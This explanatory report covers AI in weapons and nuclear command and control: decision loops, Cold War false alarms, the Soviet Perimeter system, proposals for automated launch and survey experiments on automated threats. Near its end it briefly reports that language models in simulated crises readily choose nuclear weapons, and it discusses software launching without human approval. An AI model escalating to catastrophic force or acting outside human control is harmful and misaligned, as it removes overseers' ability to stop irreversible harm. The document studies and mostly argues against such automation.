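# AI control of weapons and launch decisions, and access to dangerous AI capabilities

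## What would it mean for AI to control weapons or a launch decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human judgment, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph or drafting a plan. Armed forces use it to analyze intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and defend computer networks. Its spread has raised concerns that AI could take over the decision to fire weapons, above all nuclear weapons, and that hostile states, groups or individuals could obtain AI powerful enough to do great harm.

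AI "control" of weapons can mean several things, because using force involves several steps. Whether the weapon is a small drone or an intercontinental missile, someone has to detect a possible target or threat, assess what it is, propose ways of responding, decide among them, and carry out the decision. Software can do some of the work at each step. People speak of AI controlling weapons both when an army leaves detection to software and when it leaves the decision to software, but these are very different situations.

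### The five steps in a nuclear and a conventional case

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the United States would detect a nuclear missile attack. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track the missile in mid-flight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, the warning system assesses whether an attack is under way using two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This makes a fault in one kind of sensor less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

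Software already does part of the detecting and tracking, while human operators interpret the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, lists several things AI could add, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and picking out odd readings that point to a broken sensor. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. But a test flight and an attack begin with the same burst of heat, and Agahi points out that detecting a launch does not show whether it is a real threat. That depends on the political and military situation, which an AI system may not take into account.

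The remaining steps are proposing options, deciding and carrying out the order. Military planners have prepared war plans in advance and can draft another if time allows. Planning software could speed up that work. The president decides, and crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order.

A single drone can carry out the same five steps. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, which can recognize and track targets by themselves and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. An Altius can execute a whole mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but it reportedly does not do so in the field. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator makes the final call to engage or abort. The software detects and assesses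 the target, presents an option to a person, and flies the attack if the person agrees. This division of labor is partly a matter of operating procedure, so an army could change it without buying a different drone.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks targets or proposes options, but leaves the decision to a person and does not fire weapons itself. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI in this way to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets, which according to Agahi greatly sped up targeting.

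### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in this sequence as being in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can step in.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition in full. It expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. The Congressional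 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons explains that the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication. The Pentagon therefore classifies a guided missile that homes in on a target a person has picked as semi-autonomous.

By that test, autonomous weapons date back to at least the early 1990s. The Israeli Harpy drone could by then find and destroy enemy radar transmitters without further instruction, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, a Russian drone from 2025, loiters over an area until it finds something to attack. It reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets even where jamming has cut its radio link.

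The boundary between the categories can be hard to find. Under the Pentagon's rules, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. States have no agreed international definition to settle such cases, and the American one is under review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days.

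The difference between a person being "in the loop" and "on the loop" matters most for nuclear weapons. If the person fails to respond because they are confused, asleep or out of contact, a system that needs their approval won't launch, but a system that acts unless they stop it will.

### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. American specialists usually call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The US system, built up over decades, has about 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, phone lines and undersea cables. Cortino and Murphy describe the two demands on it as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off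 by accident or without the president's authority. These demands conflict because a safeguard against an unauthorized launch could also block an authorized one.

Launch authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States it belongs to the president alone. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

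The Congressional Research Service has described how the president would order a nuclear launch. If the warning system identified an attack, the president would join an emergency call with the secretary of defense and the country's top generals, who would present their assessment and explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president could choose one of them or, if there were time, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, for an alternative. The president would then prove his identity with codes from a card he carries and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would prepare and launch the weapons.

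The generals on the call advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule a launch order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The decision therefore belongs to one person, who knows about the attack only what sensors, analysts and the software between them have passed on.

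The decision also has a deadline. A missile fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. To retaliate before the attack damages American weapons or the network that carries the president's orders, the United States would have to detect and confirm the attack, decide how to respond, and send and execute the order in less than the flight time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

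The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration's 2022 policy described US forces as able to withstand an initial attack, so that presidents need not rely on launching while one is under way. Critics want to give up the option of a prompt launch because the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the option reply that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

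AI appeals to military planners largely because deadlines are short, and software that sorts sensor data faster might leave the president more time to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* raises the concern that AI could instead shorten the timeline until people have to rely on it to keep up.

### What "AI in nuclear command and control" can mean

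Nuclear command and control has many components, so "AI in nuclear command and control" can refer to very different uses. Some are mundane, such as detecting intruders on a military network, predicting when a part will fail, or finding the best route for a message when some links are down. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers mentioned maintenance, logistics and the secure delivery of orders among their hopes for AI. Uses in warning and planning go further, because AI would influence what the president hears, though it would not choose for him. The most extreme use is an automatic launch, in which software detects an attack and fires in response without anyone's approval. The usual reference point for automatic launch is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was built to make retaliation possible even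 if an attack had killed the leadership.

The term "AI" is equally broad. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. In the late 1950s the United States was already using one of the first computer networks to connect the centers that directed its fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. A program that follows fixed rules to track an object across a radar screen differs from a modern system that has learned from data and whose mistakes are harder to predict. A statement that AI is, or is not, in the nuclear system therefore needs to specify the kind of software and which of the five steps is meant.

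Some of the most important uses of AI lie outside nuclear command and control. An intelligence service might use AI to judge an adversary's intentions, and its report could reach the president without passing through a nuclear system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across the nuclear enterprise "and beyond" may create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand events. A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision does not address that problem.

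### How far AI has entered nuclear operations

AI has moved less far into nuclear operations than headlines suggest, at least in the United States. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that this work is one of many concerns for the Pentagon and is "clearly taking a back seat". It continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in government, similarly says that most upgrades in the current nuclear modernization program replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She thinks the likely exceptions are nuclear planning, the integration of intelligence data, and early warning.

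AI is most established in early warning, where sensors already use simpler forms of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

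Official US statements reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Officers quoted by The War Zone spoke more loosely of humans "in or at least on the loop", but insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. Having a human only "on the loop" may be sensible for routing messages, but for a launch it would amount to letting a machine alone decide, which these officers had ruled out.

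Other observers see AI as much closer to the nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says AI is being integrated into nuclear systems, but it counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment, so its claim is compatible with Scharre and Depp's. The New Republic's more alarming *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is entering the systems the military uses to predict launches and to find missiles it could disable on the ground. If that is right, a president could keep full control of American nuclear weapons and still start a war because of a software forecast. However, none of these sources reports an American system in which AI would make the launch decision.

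### How the two worries meet

The second worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rather than the software in a radar station. Frontier models can write, program, analyze documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop them mainly for civilian customers. Customers usually use the models over the internet, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run it. The developer cannot withdraw the model once people have copies.

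The first worry, about who decides to use force, and the second, about who holds the means, overlap because the abilities that make a model useful to a military planner or a network defender also make it useful to an attacker. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for maintaining nuclear warheads, uses AI to model and simulate warheads. It also leads some of the government's tests of whether frontier models pose nuclear or radiological risks.

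They also overlap in a crisis. Cortino and Murphy warn that an adversary could use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data, and that a cyberattack on part of the command system could look like the start of a larger attack and perhaps be blamed on the wrong country. A hostile group could do this kind of damage without having or controlling a nuclear weapon, if it had enough skill to corrupt the information a president sees in the few minutes he has to decide.

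## Should a nuclear launch ever be automated?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that very few scholars recommend letting software launch nuclear weapons by itself. Even those who expect AI to improve warning systems usually want people to make the final decision. Still, the Soviet Union considered an automatic system, and some American analysts think the United States now needs one.

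Whether a nuclear launch should be automated depends a lot on what would trigger it. A system could fire as soon as its sensors detected incoming missiles, or it could wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on the country's territory and its leaders had stopped responding. Most objections to automation apply much more strongly to the first kind of system.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

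The main reason to keep a person in charge is that warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that runs the warning system, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified files, test software simulating an attack had somehow entered the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

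Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which the White House aide William Odom passed on with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and found nothing, and satellites had detected no launches. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute. Participants in an emergency conference call judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

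NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown assured Carter in his memorandum that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which fits the 1979 date.

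The 1980 alarms came from a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command centers a count of detected missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed the night of June 3 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

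NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing, reported all clear at 2:28. But the Strategic Air Command's screen then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. A later reading indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. NORAD again judged the data false at 2:40. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer still called a higher-level emergency conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The officers ended the conference at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

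The fault returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and some bomber crews started their engines again. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled the alarm without calling the higher-level conference.

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Because of a satellite error, the computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The sun, clouds and satellite could line up this way near the equinox.

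Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm any launches, and Petrov expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellites were new and flawed. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual, though they could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov later said. He reported the alarm as false less than five minutes after it began.

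According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), popular accounts exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at three higher command centers could have reviewed it. Soviet practice was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. In response to a satellite warning, the country's leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which prepared the system to carry a launch order.

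In each case, the people on duty compared the alarm with other evidence. Software could do some of this too. A program that checked the radars and satellites against each other might have dismissed the 1980 alarm faster than the officers did, since they spent half an hour responding to random numbers even though they had direct sensor data showing no attack. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

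But Petrov also used his understanding of why and how a country would start a nuclear war, which is harder to program. Human judgment also helped in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because officers at the others recognized the order as a mistake. Software that simply followed correctly formatted orders would have put all of them on alert.

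### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor would produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor catches 99.9% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, we would expect one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch. We would also expect about 100 false alarms. So only about one alarm in 101 would be real, or 1%. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

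(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

If a second sensor had the same error rates and worked completely independently of the first, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Over that period there would be about 100 real attacks, and both sensors would detect nearly all of them. An alarm from both would therefore be real about 99% of the time. This is the reasoning behind the US practice of checking a warning with two kinds of sensor. But if a system launched automatically whenever both sensors gave an alarm, about one in 100 of its launches would be a response to a false alarm.

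The 99% figure also depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one false alarm in 100 affects both because they share a computer, a power supply or a piece of software. Shared false alarms would then occur once every million days, as often as real attacks, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to about 50%.

The 1980 incident was a real failure of this kind. Several command centers received false numbers from the same faulty equipment, so an officer who treated the Pentagon's screen as confirmation of the Strategic Air Command's would have counted one error twice. The faulty chip affected only the messages, and the sensors still showed no attack.

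AI could improve or worsen these odds. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, so software that recognized a faulty sensor would be especially useful. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the chance that a single sensor's alarm is real from 1% to about 9%. But if the same AI model interpreted the data from both sensors, a mistake in the model could affect both results. If that raised the share of false alarms that occur on both sensors at once from one in 100 to one in ten, the chance that a double alarm is real would fall from 50% to about 9%.

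The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was in the first place. If the daily chance rose to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about 91% of the time instead of 1%. Nobody can measure that starting probability, because there is no record of such attacks to calculate it from. Petrov was in effect estimating it when he judged that a surprise attack was unlikely. Someone would have to build an estimate, or a rule for making one, into an automated system in advance.

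A false alarm during a crisis would therefore be more convincing and probably more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about the American cases. He argued that if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, officers might have been jumpier and launched bombers.

### Missing data and deception

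Modern AI systems learn from examples, but no two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz include this lack of data among the main reasons to distrust an automated system. Data is less scarce for detecting missiles than for deciding whether to respond. Countries test missiles regularly, and Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of data on the natural phenomena that can fool a satellite. Nobody has comparable data on how an enemy behaves in the hours before a nuclear attack.

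Developers could train a system on simulated wars instead, but it would then learn the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulations. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Researchers have since tested language models in simulated nuclear crises, but the models' choices do not show what a real enemy would do.

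An enemy could also deceive the system. Podvig notes that US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 false alarms, worried about an adversary planting "stray and erroneous data" to confuse everyone and undermine the warning system. If the system could launch by itself, planted data could start a war. A third country or a terrorist group might even plant data to make two enemies fight. Disconnecting the system from the internet would help, but the US and Israeli Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility that had no such connection.

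False data can fool people too, but a person can ask for more evidence or wait when something seems odd. With an automatic system, an attacker who learned the conditions for a launch would know exactly what to fake. The attacker might also try to hide a real attack so that the system failed to retaliate, which would undermine the purpose of building it.

Knowing about such a weakness could encourage an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could hack the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

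### Irreversibility and accountability

In 2010, automated trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before anyone could correct them. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike would leave no such chance to recover, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

Steps short of a launch are easier to undo. In 1980 the bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater considered the order to start them reasonable. Podvig grants that the order was arguably reversible, but he finds it hard to justify repeating it on June 6, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. So one can accept a good deal of automation in sending alarms or preparing aircraft without accepting it for the launch.

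A supporter of automation could reply that the harm from waiting may be irreversible too, since an attack might destroy the weapons or kill the people who could order their use. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on how many weapons and commanders would survive. A country with submarines at sea usually has much less to lose by waiting than by launching in error.

The argument from accountability seems weaker to me than the argument from false alarms, 

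because it matters less who is to blame for a nuclear war than whether one happens. Cox and Williams, two scholars who favor AI in many parts of the nuclear mission, argued in 2021 that only "accountable humans" should make the moral decision to use nuclear weapons. But someone would still be responsible for an automated system: the people who designed it, and the leader who switched it on.

Accountability is more useful if it makes people careful beforehand, but its record here is mixed. Petrov believed that the investigators of the 1983 alarm tried to make him a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan similarly accused American defense officials of blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes for problems in the design of the command system.

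### The case for automation

Supporters of automation can point out that people caused some of the false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site was showing the system to a visiting party official. He ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it sent every higher command center a warning of a missile attack from China. Podvig writes that officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the reported missiles would have landed. People also get tired and panic, and they cannot process as much data as a computer. AI might raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks.

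This is a good argument for better warning software but a weak one for automatic launch, because a system that launched on warning might have acted on the commander's mistake before anyone could call off the alarm.

Automation is also attractive because software can react in seconds, while hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave leaders with less time to respond. But a country that can absorb the attack and retaliate later does not need to react that fast.

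The best argument for automation is that it could deter decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to the nuclear forces before they can order retaliation. An enemy who thought such an attack would work might be tempted to try it, but not if retaliation were certain even after the leaders' deaths. Soviet planners took this problem seriously enough to build a system for retaliating after a decapitation attack.

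### How Perimeter worked

That system was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described it in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) as lying "semi-dormant" until a high official switched it on in a crisis. In Podvig's account, the country's political and military leaders would first agree to issue the preliminary command. That command would also authorize a reserve command post to order a launch, only under certain conditions.

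Once active, the system used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found evidence of one, it checked whether the communication links to the leadership still worked. If they did not, launch authority passed to officers on duty in a protected bunker. These officers could fire command missiles, which would transmit the launch order directly to missiles in their silos and bypass the rest of the chain of command.

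Perimeter therefore left two decisions to humans, whether to activate the system and whether to launch. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build the system, told Thompson he could not say if he would have pushed the button had he been alone in that bunker.

Some early accounts left out the second decision. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He described a test on November 13, 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Soviet documents that Podvig cites show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. Under the proposal, they would have activated it in a period of high tension and told the adversary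 it was on. But the idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. The Soviet record is incomplete, but these documents are better evidence than outside descriptions of a fully automatic machine.

Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure to launch on a false alarm. Thompson writes that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader confident that retaliation would happen anyway had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The system also waited for actual explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a distant flash of infrared light.

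This gives some support to automating parts of retaliation, but automation could still lead to disastrous errors. A single accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could look like a decapitating attack. The officers in the bunker were there partly to consider such possibilities, but they would have had to do so while believing that their country had just been destroyed.

Thompson told ABC News in 2009 (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that the system was still in place but on lower alert. Russia's nuclear doctrine has moved closer to launching on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, and in 2024 the government added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep adversaries guessing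 and does not prove that Russia's procedures have changed. If they have, false alarms are more dangerous than they were in Petrov's time.

### An American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new weapons were leaving the United States too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond, so a first strike might cripple the command system before the president could act. To preserve deterrence, they wrote, the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the call.

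The concern about decapitation is reasonable, but the United States could address it without automating launch. It could let more people give the order. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An officer could misuse that authority, but a person would still be able to question a warning. The United States could also make its communications harder to destroy and use AI to search the command system for weaknesses.

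Full automation would improve on these measures only in the rare case that an attack killed or cut off the president and everyone else who could give the order, yet left the weapons and the automated system able to work. A supporter might answer that a surviving officer could refuse to retaliate, and that an enemy might count on this. But that would be an extraordinary gamble, since even Yarynich could not predict what he would do.

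To get this small gain, the United States would have to accept some risk of a mistaken automatic launch every day the system was on. It could reduce the risk by activating the system only in a crisis and requiring evidence of nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. But the more of these safeguards it added, the less the system would help with the shrinking warning times that Lowther and McGiffin emphasize. The case for full automation therefore looks weak, even for a country that takes the threat of decapitation seriously.

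### Automation as a way to make threats believable

A government could also automate its nuclear weapons to get its way in a dispute, and its incentive to do so may be stronger than its incentive to automate them for defense.

A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way around this problem, using the example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which raises the risk of an accident for both, and the other may give in to make him stop.

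In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Giving up a choice becomes an advantage if the opponent sees it happen. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated launch could have this effect. A leader who has to decide whether to start a nuclear war may back down, but a computer will carry out the launch however terrible the result, unless someone has programmed it not to.

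An automated launch system can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes that it is on. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have deterred the United States. The automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed and rejected would have come with a public warning, or at least a message to the adversary.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They recruited 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. All participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

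Respondents then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Europe. In the non-automated version, people kept control of the weapons. In the automated version, Putin announced that AI would launch a weapon if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirmed that he had switched the system on. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit versions, while the MPs read both in random order.

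The researchers measured a threat's *credibility* by how likely respondents thought Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. They measured its *effectiveness* by how much the threat made respondents oppose crossing it.

In the first public survey, an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, raised the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%. It also lowered support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia from 54% to 45%. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when it was not. About 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of those who read the non-automated version.

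That survey may have exaggerated the difference by specifying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase from the second survey. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the difference in effectiveness was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Automation did make it somewhat more effective, as MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

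Oddly, MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, and that they could not expect to bargain with a computer. The MPs might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test these explanations.

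The results therefore give the commitment theory only partial support. The 2026 article summarizes them as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but no single group showed both effects consistently. The effect was small among the MPs, who matter most because politicians make these decisions. Answering a survey about an imaginary crisis is also very different from facing a real one. Still, a government looking for leverage might find even a small advantage attractive.

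### One country's advantage and everyone's danger

An automated threat works by making nuclear war more likely, or at least seem more likely. The country that makes the threat may get what it wants, but other countries share the risk. In the first public survey, respondents put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake about 13 percentage points higher when the launch was automated. MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might itself persuade the target to give in, so a government could benefit from a system that looked unsafe.

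The trigger in the experiment was also much easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter's. It required only a report that NATO had launched missiles or deployed strike aircraft, while Perimeter's required a nuclear explosion. In a war zone, radar operators might see many objects that resembled either missiles or strike aircraft. To take another invented number, if each crisis with such a system carried a 1% chance of an accidental launch, the chance of at least one in ten crises would be nearly 10%.

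If one country gained from automation, its rivals would have a reason to automate too. In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still steer, and if both drivers do it, they crash. Two automated systems could also react to each other. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, causing a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that an unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

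Each government might therefore have a reason to automate, even though all would be safer if none did. This is a reason for international limits, and several nuclear-armed states have made pledges about human control. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that countries facing such threats could announce in advance that they will not give in. This might discourage a government from making the threat, but if it made the threat anyway, both sides would find it harder to back down.

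## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

An automatic launch system, like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead generate a response to a description of a situation, and it is hard to know what they will recommend without testing them. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that such models already advise human strategists. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary countries, or asked them for advice in imaginary crises, to see how often they choose nuclear weapons.

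These experiments are based on war games, in which people play the leaders or commanders of opposing sides. Armed forces use war games to train officers and to study situations they have little real data on, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication.

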